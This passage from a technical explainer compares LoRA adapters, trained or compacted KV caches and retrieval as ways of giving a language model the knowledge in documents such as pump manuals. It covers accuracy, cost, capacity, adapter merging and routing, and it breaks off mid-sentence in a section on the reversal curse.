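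### Storing a document in a KV cache

Cartridges and Compaction work on the model's KV cache and leave its weights unchanged. For every token a transformer reads, each attention layer computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value. When the model generates a token, each layer computes a query for the current position, compares it with all the stored keys, and takes an average of the values in which those with the best-matching keys count most. The KV cache stores the keys and values so that the model doesn't have to recompute them for every new token.

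The cache grows with the text. Carraz Rakotonirina and colleagues report a cache of 850 mebibytes for 6,000 tokens on Qwen3-8B, or about 0.15 megabytes per token. At that rate, a 60,000-token manual would need a cache of about 9 gigabytes. Cartridges and Compaction replace this cache with a smaller one.

In *Cartridges*, Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025) trained the smaller cache directly. They filled a fixed number of slots, for example 2,048, with the keys and values of the document's first 2,048 tokens, then adjusted those keys and values by gradient descent with the model frozen. As with LoRA, training on the raw text gave a cache that could recite the document but answered other kinds of questions badly. Training on synthetic conversations with context distillation solved this. Across their tests, the trained caches performed as well as having the full document in the prompt and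 used 38.6 times less memory.

Eyuboglu and colleagues also compared Cartridges with LoRA adapters of the same size. In one test, the model translated from Kalamang, a language with few speakers, using what it had learned from a textbook. When both were about 0.6 gigabytes, the Cartridge scored 4.5 points higher than the LoRA adapter on a 100-point measure of overlap with the correct translation.

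Compaction avoids gradient training. Zweiger, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Fast KV Compaction via Attention Matching*, first have the model repeat the document and record the queries that it computes while doing so. These stand in for the queries that later questions will produce. In the fastest version, the program keeps the keys that received the most attention and discards the rest. It then solves for a weight and a new value for each kept key, so that two conditions hold as nearly as possible for every recorded query $q$:

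$$\sum_{j=1}^{T} e^{q\cdot k_j}\approx\sum_{i=1}^{t} w_i\,e^{q\cdot c_i}$$

$$\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{T} e^{q\cdot k_j}\,v_j}{\sum_{j=1}^{T} e^{q\cdot k_j}}\approx\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{t} w_i\,e^{q\cdot c_i}\,u_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{t} w_i\,e^{q\cdot c_i}}$$

- $k_j$ and $v_j$ are the original key and value of token $j$, and $T$ is the number of tokens in the document.
- $c_i$ is a kept key, $u_i$ is its new value, and $t$ is the number of kept keys.
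- $w_i$ is the weight of a kept key, roughly the number of original keys it stands for.

The first condition preserves the total attention the model gives the document. Without the weights, a document cut from 10,000 keys to 200 would get too little attention relative to the question that follows it. The second condition preserves what the model gets when it attends to the document. If the KP-40 manual warns about the hot casing in ten places with nearly identical keys, one kept key with a weight of 10 can replace all ten. Meeting each condition is a least-squares problem, which a computer solves in seconds.

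Compaction's near-perfect scores in the table come from a cache half the size of the original. Carraz Rakotonirina and colleagues found that its scores dropped with stronger compression, from 66.4 to 19.3 on the earnings reports when the cache was 20 times smaller, and from 87.7 to 46.5 on the patient records when it was 100 times smaller. Cartridges lost only about four points on the patient records at that size, and they beat LoRA adapters of equal size on every collection. Zweiger and colleagues had better results for Compaction on research papers, where Qwen3-4B scored 41.6 with a cache 20 times smaller and 44.4 with the full one. They found that scores fall faster on text dense with information. When the cache is 20 times smaller, an average earnings report keeps only about 51 slots, and almost any figure in the report may turn up in a question.

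Cartridges are harder to train reliably. They failed on Gemma-3-12B, and Figuerola Hurtado got only 11.9% with them but attributed the low score to a home-made implementation. Still, both cache methods also avoid rereading a document, and they were more accurate than LoRA on Qwen3-8B.

### A test that the adapter won

Figuerola Hurtado found the opposite on 15 documents. The adapter correctly answered 84.2% of the questions with known answers. The base model correctly answered 58.9% when given five passages found by BM25, a standard keyword search method, and 65.6% when given the correct passage, which is almost 19 points below the adapter.

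Part of the gap comes from the scoring program, which matched the words of each answer against a reference answer. If the reference answer is "5,000 operating hours", an adapter trained on answers in this style will tend to produce that phrase. The base model, reading the manual, might write "every 5,000 hours in liquid hotter than 80 °C". This is correct, but the program would mark it wrong because neither phrase contains the other and they share only two words. Figuerola Hurtado acknowledges the bias and treats the retrieval score as a lower bound.

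The adapter's training data also covered the tested facts, in differently worded questions. Carraz Rakotonirina and colleagues used test questions that were closer to what customers ask. The questions came from existing benchmarks, so they could be about details that no training example had covered.

The small, compressed Gemma model that read the passages was also weak. It failed about a third of the questions even when given the correct passage. Some of these failures may be correct answers worded differently from the expected ones, but the published scores don't distinguish them from wrong answers. Figuerola Hurtado suggests rescoring the answers with a judge model, which could tell them apart.

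The search step also limits accuracy. Keyword search put the correct passage among its first five results for 86% of the questions, so a good reader with fair scoring might have reached about 86%, slightly above the adapter. Carraz Rakotonirina and colleagues used a search that compares meanings rather than words, and it found the right document among its first ten results about 95% of the time.

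Figuerola Hurtado's result shows that an adapter can reliably recall a limited set of facts when the questions are reworded. A pump company that knows its customers' 500 most common questions could use such an adapter to answer them. But to show that the adapter beats retrieval, the company would have to fine-tune the retrieval reader on the same style of answer and then compare the two.

### Adapter and text together

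A company can attach an adapter and also put text from the documents in the prompt. Back and colleagues tested this combination on NarrativeQA, which has questions about long stories, and QuALITY, which has multiple-choice questions about articles and stories. They tried one adapter trained on a whole document, and also sets of smaller adapters, each trained on one piece of it. When they used the smaller adapters, software found the three pieces most relevant to the question and merged their adapters. NarrativeQA scores measure word overlap with a reference answer, and QuALITY scores are the percentage of questions answered correctly.

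| Method | Llama-3.1-8B, NarrativeQA | Llama-3.1-8B, QuALITY | Qwen3-8B, NarrativeQA | Qwen3-8B, QuALITY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One adapter, no text | 27.05 | 42.42 | 25.78 | 44.10 |
| Retrieved passages | 29.20 | 63.79 | 31.15 | 64.53 |
| Full text | 33.81 | 70.20 | 35.22 | 72.89 |
| One adapter and full text | 35.39 | 64.12 | 32.34 | 67.49 |
| Three merged adapters and full text | 38.78 | 69.22 | 37.23 | 76.26 |
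| Three merged adapters and retrieved passages | 35.55 | 60.34 | 37.64 | 64.31 |

On QuALITY, both of the models Back and colleagues tested scored nearly 30 points lower with the adapter alone than with the full text. Carraz Rakotonirina and colleagues found a gap of 9 points on the same benchmark. They trained with distillation at rank 64, while Back and colleagues used rank 16, so the way an adapter is made probably accounts for much of the difference between the two results.

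Back and colleagues conclude that LoRA with added context outperforms LoRA, full text or retrieval alone, but their results support this only for some combinations. They tested four models on two benchmarks, which gives eight comparisons with the full text alone. Adding three merged adapters to the full text raised the score in seven of the eight. Adding one adapter for the whole document raised it in four and lowered it in four. Adding the single best-matching small adapter lowered it in seven, once by 11.5 points.

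The table leaves out the combination of a single adapter with retrieved passages. For all four models, its published QuALITY scores are identical, to two decimal places, to the adapter's scores without any text. Either the passages changed nothing or someone copied the wrong row, so these scores are best ignored.

The word-overlap measure may also overstate the adapters' performance on NarrativeQA, because an adapter trained on short answers can bring the model's wording closer to the reference without adding any information. Wording doesn't affect scores on multiple-choice questions, and on those, using one adapter with the full text improved only the smallest of the four models.

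In *Rethinking LoRA Memory Through the Lens of KV Cache Compression*, Zuo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested when an adapter helps. They trained one adapter per document on stories and patient records, then deleted more and more of the document's KV cache. With most of the cache intact, the adapter added little and sometimes hurt results on the stories. With the cache empty, it added 13 to 21 points of word overlap. It added about half as much when 99% of the cache was deleted, leaving about 160 tokens of a story.

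They also varied when the adapter was switched on. It usually worked best, or nearly best, to let the base model read the document and switch the adapter on only for writing the answer. An adapter trained on questions and answers has not been trained to read documents, and its weight changes seem to disturb the keys and values that the model computes for the text. This could explain some of the losses that Back and colleagues saw. A company that combines an adapter with document reading should test this order.

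There is little evidence for very long documents. Back and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on 30 documents of 101,000 to 364,000 tokens from the LongBench v2 benchmark. It answered 20% of the questions correctly with the full text in its prompt and 30% from one adapter. The difference is three questions, and 20% is below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. On 20 other documents of more than 100,000 tokens, retrieval scored 32.80 and the adapter 24.37.

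### The dispute over Parametric RAG

Su, Tang and colleagues introduced Parametric RAG, which retrieves adapters instead of text, in a 2025 paper of that name. They trained a LoRA adapter for each document in advance. For each question, they found the relevant documents, merged their adapters and let the model answer. According to Carraz Rakotonirina and colleagues, Su, Tang and colleagues reported more accurate and faster answers than ordinary RAG.

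A follow-up weakened the claim about accuracy. In *Understanding Parametric Knowledge Injection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), Tang, Su and two co-authors from the first paper found that such methods do not consistently beat RAG with text. Combining the two gave the best results. The finding carries some weight because the researchers were correcting a claim about their own method.

Carraz Rakotonirina and colleagues object that both papers tested on Wikipedia paragraphs, which the models had presumably read in pretraining. An adapter for such a paragraph may only have to strengthen an existing memory, whereas an adapter for a new pump manual has to create one. The accuracy gain may still be real, since retrieved text might also work better on familiar subjects, but it may not carry over to new documents. When Carraz Rakotonirina and colleagues merged adapters for documents that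 the model had not seen, accuracy collapsed.

Document length is another difference. Back and colleagues note that Parametric RAG drew on several short, separate documents, with little for each adapter to store and each fact stated in full in one place. A 300-page manual gives an adapter much more to store, and some of its facts are spread across several sections.

### Cost per question

Training an adapter is a single large expense, while reading a document is a smaller one that recurs with every question. The adapter pays for itself after $N$ questions:

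$$N=\frac{C_{\text{train}}}{c_{\text{read}}}$$

- $C_{\text{train}}$ is the computing time needed to train the adapter.
- $c_{\text{read}}$ is the computing time needed to read the document once.

Suppose the pump manual has 60,000 tokens. Zweiger and colleagues measured 7 seconds for Gemma-3-12B to read that much on one H200, a data-centre GPU. Eyuboglu and colleagues needed about 30 minutes on eight H100 GPUs, or 14,400 GPU-seconds, to train a Cartridge for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. A LoRA adapter trained on similar data with the same loss should need a comparable amount. If the model would otherwise reread the manual for every question, the adapter saves as much GPU time as its training used after 14,400 / 7, or about 2,060, questions. At 100 questions a day, that takes three weeks, and the adapter must be trained again whenever the manual is revised.

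The estimate is rough because it combines different models and GPUs. Carraz Rakotonirina and colleagues report much faster reading, 120,000 tokens in 0.4 to 0.8 seconds on H200 GPUs, but don't say how many they used. At that speed, reading the 60,000-token manual would take 0.2 to 0.4 seconds. If they used one GPU, the adapter would have to answer 36,000 to 72,000 questions to save as much GPU time as it took to make, or 4,500 to 9,000 if they used eight.

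The adapter takes longer to break even against retrieval. Five retrieved passages come to about 4,800 tokens, which the model would process in a little over half a second at the speed Zweiger and colleagues measured. The adapter would then break even after about 26,000 questions. All these figures assume that the answers are equally good, but on Qwen3-8B, LoRA scored nine points lower than putting the document in the prompt.

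With prompt caching, a server can keep the manual's KV cache after the first reading and reuse it for later questions, which removes almost all of the reading time. The cache still occupies several gigabytes of GPU memory, and the model has to attend to it for every token it generates. Eyuboglu and colleagues found that the peak throughput of Llama 8B on one H100 fell 77-fold when the context grew from 1,000 to 120,000 tokens. On a busy server, an adapter helps mostly by avoiding this memory use and per-token work.

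Compaction is a strong competitor here. Based on the times Zweiger and colleagues give for each stage, its fastest version takes about 15 seconds for 60,000 tokens. That is roughly as long as reading the manual twice, so it would save time by the third question. The most accurate version takes about 12 minutes, which would take about 100 questions to recoup.

Measured speeds for LoRA itself are less conclusive. Back and colleagues timed 30 questions about one story on Llama-3.1-8B and found LoRA faster overall than putting the full text in the prompt. Their timing included loading the adapter but not training it. With one common software optimisation switched off, the model took about twice as long to answer with an adapter as without one, given the same prompts. Figuerola Hurtado reports 2.9 seconds per question for retrieval and 0.3 to 0.8 seconds for the adapter, but did not measure the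 adapter's speed separately.

All of these figures suggest that training makes little sense for a document that people rarely ask about. Zuo and colleagues say that long prompts or retrieval may still be better for one-off questions when there is room for the text.

### Sources and corrections

Retrieval also leaves a record of where an answer came from. If the assistant tells a customer to replace the seal after 5,000 hours, the software can show the paragraph from the KP-40 manual next to the answer, and the customer can see that the paragraph applies only to hot liquids. With an adapter, there is no retrieved paragraph to show. An engineer could train the adapter to name a page with each answer, but the model would generate the page number the same way it generates the rest of the answer, and either could be wrong.

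Retrieval also makes errors in the documents easier to correct. Suppose the company discovers that the seal needs replacing every 6,000 hours instead of every 8,000. An employee edits the manual and updates its entry in the store, and the next customer gets the new figure. With an adapter, the company has to generate new questions and answers, train again, and test that the old figure is gone and the other facts remain. Until it finishes, customers keep getting the wrong interval. Carraz Rakotonirina and colleagues point out that a trained KV cache is also harder to inspect or update than a retrieved passage.

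The company can cover both needs by keeping the manuals in a document store alongside the adapter. It can then look up the source for any answer that matters, such as a pressure limit or a safety instruction, and use the adapter alone when a mistake would do little harm.

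## How much can adapters hold, and can many be combined?

A higher rank raises the limit on how many facts a LoRA adapter can store, but in practice the limit is low. In one series of tests, an adapter with about 100 million parameters ran out of room somewhere between 25 and 50 documents. Training one adapter per document gets around this, but then software has to find the right adapter for each question. Merging several adapters in case the first choice is wrong can erase almost everything they added.

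### Capacity and rank

Back and colleagues looked for the point at which an adapter can hold no more facts. They reused the two sets of facts from their layer tests, invented ten-digit phone numbers and false statements from a set called CounterFact. A phone number had to match character for character, so the right digits in a different layout counted as wrong. CounterFact is usually scored by the share of statements for which the model gives the false answer a higher probability than the true one. For the pump company, the phone numbers resemble new part numbers, and CounterFact resembles a revised service interval that has to replace an old one.

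Adapters of rank 2 to 1,024 were each trained for 1,500 steps on 1,000 to 20,000 tokens. For the same number of tokens, higher-rank adapters scored better, though each increase in rank helped less than the one before. At a given rank, accuracy stayed high up to a certain number of tokens and then fell sharply. Lower-rank adapters reached that point with fewer tokens.

A higher rank also costs more parameters, so they calculated how much each adapter stored per parameter:

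$$E=\frac{T_{\max}}{P}$$

- $T_{\max}$ is the largest load, in tokens, at which accuracy stays above a chosen threshold such as 80% or 90%.
- $P$ is the number of trained parameters.

On both sets, $E$ was highest at a low rank, around 4, and declined at higher ranks. A large adapter therefore holds more than a small one, but less than several small ones with the same total number of parameters.

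These limits are less firm than they look, because every load got the same number of training steps. Each run had 1,500 steps of eight examples, or 12,000 examples in total. A phone-book entry takes about 25 tokens, so the smallest load has about 40 entries and the largest about 800. If each example was one entry, training repeated each entry about 300 times at the smallest load but only about 15 times at the largest. Some of the drop may therefore come from too little training on each entry, and Back and colleagues limit their finding to a fixed training set-up.

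They also set $\alpha$ equal to the rank, which cancels the division by $r$ that normally keeps the size of the correction steady. High ranks may therefore have needed a lower learning rate, and without one they would look less efficient than they are.

With Qwen3 base models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, scores on the paper introductions rose clearly from 0.6 to 1.7 billion and from 8 to 14 billion, but hardly at all in between. The cause of these gains is uncertain, because an adapter of a given rank also has more parameters on a larger model. Two popular variants of LoRA, DoRA and PiSSA, brought no consistent gain. On questions about long stories with Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary LoRA scored 27.05, DoRA 25.04 and PiSSA 8.56, while on Qwen3-8B DoRA was slightly ahead.

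### From 25 documents to 99

Figuerola Hurtado increased the number of documents and the rank in turn. Each collection contained the previous one, so the 50 documents included the first 25. Recall here is the share of questions with known answers that the model got right without any text in the prompt:

| Documents | Rank | Adapter parameters per document | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 64 | 4.1 million | 71.1% |
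| 50 | 64 | 2.1 million | 50.0% |
| 50 | 128 | 4.1 million | 64.0% |
| 99 | 128 | 2.1 million | 55.2% |
| 99 | 256 | 4.2 million | 61.6% |

Recall was 50% to 55% with about two million parameters per document and 62% to 71% with about four million. Doubling the rank whenever the collection doubled therefore recovered most of the lost recall. Shortening the training answers for the older documents later raised recall again, so part of the remaining decline came from the training data. Each row is a single training run, so the results show a trend but don't establish a rule for choosing the rank.

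Doubling the rank helps only if the adapter is full, and Figuerola Hurtado suggests a way to tell. When an adapter is full, recall falls on all the documents and the validation loss settles at a higher level. When documents interfere with each other, the loss stays the same but the model mixes them up, for example by giving the KP-50's seal number for the KP-40. At 50 documents and rank 64, the loss had risen but mix-ups had not, which pointed to a full adapter.

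The step to rank 256 shows how easily this diagnosis can go wrong. Recall on the 99 documents at first fell below the result for rank 128 because the learning rate was too high for the larger adapter, but the drop looked like a sign that extra capacity didn't help. Figuerola Hurtado first suspected that a shorter length limit had cut off some training examples, but a count that took minutes showed that every question and answer was intact. The lower ranks all shared one learning rate, so those comparisons may contain a smaller error of the same kind.

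Thinking Machines avoided this problem by trying several learning rates at every rank from 1 to 512. The lower-rank adapters each fell behind full fine-tuning after a number of steps that depended on their rank, but they kept learning, only more slowly.

This means it is harder to tell when an adapter is full than the other two studies suggest. Both measured accuracy at the end of a run of fixed length, so their results can't distinguish an adapter with no room left from one that needed more training. A pump company with a disappointing adapter could first adjust the learning rate and train for longer before trying a higher rank. It should be careful about using large batches to speed up training, because in some of Thinking Machines' tests, LoRA's performance fell more than full fine-tuning's as the batch size grew, and raising the rank didn't help.

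### Bits per parameter

A theoretical estimate gives much higher limits. In later experiments with invented biographies, Allen-Zhu and Li measured how much information a model can store in each parameter. They counted in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Their invented people had one of 67,200 birth dates, 200 birth cities, 300 universities, 100 subjects and 263 employers, so the details of one person amount to

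$$\log_2(67{,}200\times 200\times 300\times 100\times 263)\approx 47\ \text{bits}.$$

They trained models of many sizes from scratch on as many as 20 million such people and calculated how many bits each model must store to reach its accuracy. With enough training, the models consistently stored about two bits per parameter. They estimated that a model with seven billion parameters could store more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a newer estimate by Morris and colleagues of about 3.6 bits per parameter, and gives a range of two to four.

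At rank 128, Figuerola Hurtado's adapter has 206 million parameters. At an estimated two bits per parameter, it could hold 412 million bits, or about 51 megabytes. The questions for the first 15 documents covered about 1,000 facts, so 99 similar documents would contain about 6,600. At a generous 100 bits per answer, those facts would take up 660,000 bits, less than 0.2% of the estimated capacity. Yet the adapter got only 55.2% of the answers right.

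The gap is even larger for phone numbers. Back and colleagues also trained a rank-32 adapter on 64,000 tokens of the phone book, about 2,600 numbers, and found that it saturated. Ten random digits carry about 33 bits, so the numbers total about 85,000 bits. An adapter of this rank on Llama-3.1-8B has roughly 88 million parameters, which could in theory store 2,000 times as much.

Much of the difference probably comes from repetition. Allen-Zhu and Li reached two bits per parameter only when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and one bit when it appeared 100 times. By the same arithmetic as before, Figuerola Hurtado's run on 99 documents covered each fact about 100 times, while the rank-32 adapter may have been trained on each phone number fewer than five times.

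Irrelevant text also uses up capacity. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed seven junk tokens with every useful token and showed the model each useful fact 100 times, it stored 20 times less useful knowledge. With 1,000 repetitions, it stored only 1.3 times less. Manuals contain much text that nobody will ask about, such as legal notices repeated in every chapter, and an adapter trained on the full text has to fit that too.

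The estimate also comes from networks in which all weights were trainable from the start. An adapter can only add a low-rank correction to a network already trained for other things, and the biography experiments don't show that its parameters can store as much.

The two-bit figure can therefore show that an adapter is too small, but not that it is large enough. For a pump manual, it rules out almost no adapters. If the manual has 3,000 facts of 33 bits each, 50,000 parameters would be enough in theory, and even a rank-1 adapter has three million. The company can find the real limit only by testing adapters on its own questions.

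If the company merges the adapter into the base model and then compresses the merged weights to save memory, the level of compression may affect how much knowledge the model can store. Allen-Zhu and Li found that compressing to eight bits per weight did no harm, but compressing to four bits reduced the knowledge stored to 0.7 bits per parameter.

An adapter's useful limit may also be lower than its storage limit if adding facts damages the rest of the model before the adapter is full. Pletenev and colleagues (2025) raise this possibility in the title of *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter without Harming LLM?*

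### One adapter per document

Small adapters store more per parameter, so one way to teach a model a large collection is to split the collection among several adapters. The pump company could train one adapter on the KP-40 manual and another on the KP-50 manual. When the KP-40 manual changes, the company only has to retrain the first adapter. The drawback is storage, since a rank-64 adapter for Figuerola Hurtado's model takes up 413 megabytes, and a hundred would take up 41 gigabytes.

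Back and colleagues tested the idea on the 64,000-token phone book by comparing the saturated rank-32 adapter with eight rank-4 adapters, each trained on an eighth of the entries. Both arrangements had the same total number of parameters. For each question, they attached the small adapter that held the answer. The eight small adapters stayed accurate and beat the base model with the whole phone book in its prompt.

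The comparison also seems to have favoured the small adapters by giving them more passes over their data. According to the published settings, every adapter in this test trained for 1,500 steps. Each small adapter would therefore have trained on each of its roughly 320 numbers about 38 times, while the large one would have trained on each of its numbers about five times. A fairer test would train the large adapter eight times as long. Back and colleagues acknowledge that the result is expected from the design, and present it as a proof of concept.

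### Finding the right adapter

In real use, software has to choose the adapter for each question, which is called routing. A common method uses an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The software embeds the question and attaches the adapter for the document whose list is most similar to the question's.

Back and colleagues tried this on the 15 paper introductions, with one adapter per paper. It did clearly worse than perfect routing, and worse than a single adapter trained on all 15 papers. The single adapter contains the answer to every question, whereas the software can choose a per-paper adapter that doesn't. If it sends a question about the KP-40 to the KP-50 adapter, the model may well confidently give the KP-50's part number.

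Splitting one long document among several adapters can also lower accuracy, because an answer may depend on more than one part. On questions about long stories, Llama-3.1-8B scored 27.05 with one adapter for the whole story and 19.95 with the best-matching adapter for a single piece. Qwen3-8B scored 25.78 and 19.13. The single-piece adapters also had a lower rank and less training, so splitting is probably not the only cause of the lower scores.

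The pump company may not need a search. If customers choose their pump from a menu before they ask, the software can attach the right adapter, and routing is nearly perfect as long as customers choose correctly. A question that compares two pumps would still need both adapters.

### The arithmetic of merging

To guard against a wrong choice, software can take the three best-matching adapters and merge them into one. The simplest way to combine $N$ adapters is to add up their corrections. Placing the $B$ matrices side by side and stacking the $A$ matrices does this in one step, so engineers call it concatenation:

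$$\begin{pmatrix}B_1 & B_2 & \cdots & B_N\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}A_1\\ A_2\\ \vdots\\ A_N\end{pmatrix}=\sum_{i=1}^{N}B_iA_i$$

Here $A_i$ and $B_i$ are the two matrices of adapter $i$. The sum can be up to $N$ times as large as a single correction, which pushes the model much further from its base weights than any one adapter did in training. Scaled concatenation divides the sum by $N$ to give the true average.

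Linear averaging, as Back and colleagues define it, averages the $A$ and $B$ matrices separately. For two adapters, the result is

$$\frac{B_1+B_2}{2}\cdot\frac{A_1+A_2}{2}=\frac{1}{4}\left(B_1A_1+B_2A_2+B_1A_2+B_2A_1\right).$$

The last two terms each combine half of one adapter with half of another, and those halves were never trained together. Either kind of average also weakens the adapter that holds the answer and adds the other adapters' corrections to its own.

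TIES, short for "trim, elect sign and merge", tries to reduce this interference. It first sets the numbers closest to zero in each adapter to zero. At each position, it then checks whether the positive or negative numbers have the larger total, ignoring sign, and averages only the numbers on that side. Suppose three adapters have +0.60, −0.50 and +0.02 at the same position. A plain average gives +0.04, because the first two almost cancel out. TIES drops the +0.02 as too small, finds that the positive side is larger, and keeps +0.60. It discards the second adapter's −0.50, which is a loss if that adapter held the answer.

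A fourth method, DARE, deletes numbers at random and scales up the rest.

When Back and colleagues merged the three best-matching adapters for the paper introductions, TIES was the best merging method. It beat routing to a single adapter and almost matched the one adapter trained on everything. Linear averaging came close, DARE did worse, and unscaled concatenation failed badly. With scaling, concatenation did about as well as linear averaging, so its main problem had been the size of the correction.

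They then measured the effect of merging alone by removing routing errors. They merged between one and five adapters, always including the one with the answer. Accuracy was highest with one adapter and fell with each one added. Merging therefore helps only when it prevents enough routing errors to outweigh this loss of accuracy.

### Results with hundreds of documents

Carraz Rakotonirina and colleagues tested routing and merging on collections of up to 496 documents, with the one-adapter-per-document set-up from their comparison with prompts. For each question, a search returned the best-matching passages, and software averaged the adapters of the documents those passages came from. The scores for Qwen3-8B show the loss at each stage:

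| Documents | Correct adapter | Adapter for the top passage | Merged adapters | No document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IT support notes | 74.3 | 57.4 | 23.5 (top 3 passages) | 21.1 |
| Earnings reports | 49.0 | 34.5 | 4.9 (top 3 passages) | 2.9 |
| Articles and stories | 73.7 | 70.8 | 44.2 (top 10 passages) | 43.6 |

On the support notes, search errors lowered the score by about 17 points, and merging three adapters instead of using one lowered it by another 34. The merged model scored barely higher than the base model with no document.

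The benefit seems to last through more merging for the articles and stories, but mainly because their passages come from fewer documents. The top three passages came from 1.4 different articles on average, compared with three different support notes. By the top ten passages, which came from about five articles, the benefit was gone for the articles too.

Neither a larger adapter nor a better merging method solved the problem. With ten passages, scores were about the same regardless of adapter size. With five passages, plain averaging, concatenation, TIES and DARE scored within about one point of each other, for example about 5 on the earnings reports and 22 on the support notes. In Back and colleagues' results, by contrast, concatenation failed and TIES helped. The difference in concatenation would be explained if the software for the larger test scaled the concatenated adapters. The difference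 in TIES may come from the data, since a better method can recover little when merging has already removed nearly all the benefit.

A single adapter trained on the whole collection scored 40.0 on the support notes and 13.0 on the earnings reports, clearly beating three merged adapters on both. On the articles and stories, it beat them only when the search returned five passages.

However, the joint adapter did much worse than the single adapter that the search ranked first, which scored 57.4 and 34.5 on the same two collections. Back and colleagues found the reverse on the paper introductions. The size of the collections probably explains the disagreement. The 15 introductions total about 14,000 tokens, which one adapter can hold reasonably well, while the support notes have 748,000 and the earnings reports 392,000. Figuerola Hurtado's adapters did best with four million parameters per document.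 At that rate, 496 documents would need an adapter of two billion parameters, a quarter the size of the base model.

These results suggest training one joint adapter for a dozen short documents, but a separate adapter for each document when there are several hundred, with the software attaching only the best-matching adapter. This conclusion applies to a single search step and standard merging. Carraz Rakotonirina and colleagues note that better filtering or routing might improve the results.

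### A library of a thousand adapters

Comparing every adapter in full is slow in an even larger library, and the documents themselves may not be available to search. In *LoRA-Augmented Generation (LAG) for Knowledge-Intensive Language Tasks*, Fleshman and Van Durme (2025) proposed a router that uses only the adapters' weights. They trained 1,000 rank-8 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B, each on a different Wikipedia article, and five more for tasks such as fact checking and question answering. The router picks one article adapter and one task adapter for each token at each layer.

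The method assumes that an adapter reacts most strongly to the kind of text it trained on. In advance, a program rewrites each adapter's two matrices, without changing their product, so that the rows of the new matrix $A_i^{*}$ run from the strongest direction to the weakest. For each token, the router then computes two scores:

$$s_i=\left|a_i\cdot x\right|\qquad\qquad t_i=\left\lVert A_i^{*}x\right\rVert$$

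- $x$ is the list of numbers that represents the token at that layer.
- $a_i$ is the first row of $A_i^{*}$, the direction in which adapter $i$ reacts most.
- $s_i$ is a quick score that uses only this row.
- $t_i$ is a more accurate score that uses the whole matrix.

The router computes $s_i$ for all 1,000 adapters, keeps the best 20, computes $t_i$ for those, and attaches the best one. This takes about a seventh of the computation needed to score every adapter in full.

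Fleshman and Van Durme compared the results with those of a model that always had the correct article and task adapters. The scores below are percentages of that model's performance. The first column of scores averages five kinds of task, and the second covers question answering alone:

| Source of knowledge | Task adapter | All tasks | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | No | 59.5 | 86.0 |
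| Article adapter found by keyword search | No | 62.6 | 80.5 |
| Retrieved text | No | 72.0 | 89.9 |
| Article adapter chosen by LAG | Yes | 92.1 | 86.0 |
| Article adapter found by keyword search | Yes | 92.2 | 86.4 |
| Retrieved text | Yes | 95.0 | 94.7 |

LAG averaged 92.1%, compared with 72.0% for retrieved text without a task adapter. Adding a task adapter raised retrieved text to 95.0%, and there was no statistically significant difference between the three methods that used task adapters. Most of LAG's lead over retrieved text alone therefore seems to come from the task adapter rather than from knowledge of the articles.

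On question answering, the task closest to the pump company's, LAG did no better than the base model. On TriviaQA, one of the two question sets, the base model answered 50.8% correctly, and the correct adapters didn't improve that, probably because the model had already been trained on these Wikipedia articles, as in the tests of Parametric RAG.

The experiment shows that routing among a thousand adapters is computationally practical, but it is less clear whether LAG chooses better adapters. In Back and colleagues' tests on pieces of long documents, LAG's router scored 36.3% on multiple-choice questions, while ordinary embedding search scored 37.8%.

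### Combining caches instead of weights

Cartridges, the small trained KV caches, can be combined in a way that merged adapters cannot. The software places the caches of the retrieved documents one after another and leaves their values unchanged. Carraz Rakotonirina and colleagues used a training method from *Cartridges at Scale* (2026), by Hardalov, Iglesias and de Gispert, who also co-wrote the comparison.

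When the search returned ten passages instead of one, Cartridges' score rose from 70.8 to 83.2 on the patient records and from 72.5 to 74.6 on the articles and stories. On the support notes, it stayed at about 71, while merged adapters lost nearly all their performance. Overall, Cartridges matched ordinary text retrieval and scored 29 points higher than the methods that change weights.

This is likely because the documents stay separate. Attention can give most of its weight to the KP-40's entries in the cache and very little to the KP-50's, whereas a merged adapter applies one blended correction to every token. But separate storage isn't enough by itself. Compacted caches, which the software also placed one after another, fell from 65.4 to 26.4 on the support notes. Cartridges seem to work side by side because of their special training.

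Heavy compression still lowers scores when the documents are full of numbers. On the earnings reports, with ten passages, Cartridges' score fell from 50.7 to 22.1 when the caches were compressed to a twentieth of their original size instead of half. Every cache also takes up GPU memory while the model answers, whereas a merged adapter stays the same size however many documents went into it, unless the software merges adapters by concatenating them.

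## How reliably does the model use what it has learned?

A model with an adapter trained on varied questions can answer similar questions fairly well. It is much less reliable when a question reverses the direction in which it learned a fact, when the answer combines two facts, or when the documents don't contain the answer. Engineers can often fix the first two weaknesses by adding reversed questions and inferences to the training data. The third is harder to fix. Training on new facts can also make the model wrong about things it used to get right.

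Suppose the pump company trains an adapter on the fact that the KP-40 takes shaft seal 7731-C. A separate parts list, also in the training data, states that this seal swells in oil. The collection has nothing about a pump called the KP-45. These questions then test different abilities:

| Ability | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the fact | Complete the sentence: "The KP-40 takes shaft seal ..." | 7731-C |
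| Answering a reworded question | What seal should I order for my KP-40? | 7731-C |
| Answering a reversed question | Which pump takes seal 7731-C? | The KP-40 |
| Combining facts | Can I pump oil with a KP-40? | Not with its standard seal |
| Knowing where the material ends | Which seal fits the KP-45? | The manuals don't say |

Varied training text mostly takes care of rewording, as Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies showed. The other abilities need more than that.

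### The reversal curse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented statements such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". In one set of 30 facts the name always came first, and in another the description did. Each fact appeared in 30 different wordings. They then asked new questions in both directions:

| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
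|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The model did not learn the reverse direction, even partially. Given a description, it assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random name from the training set. Larger models, other training settings and more data made no difference. Paraphrases didn't help either, but they all kept the original order. Models could easily reverse the statement when it was in the prompt.

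The cause lies in what next-token training rewards. For a sentence with tokens $x_1$ to $x_T$, training raises

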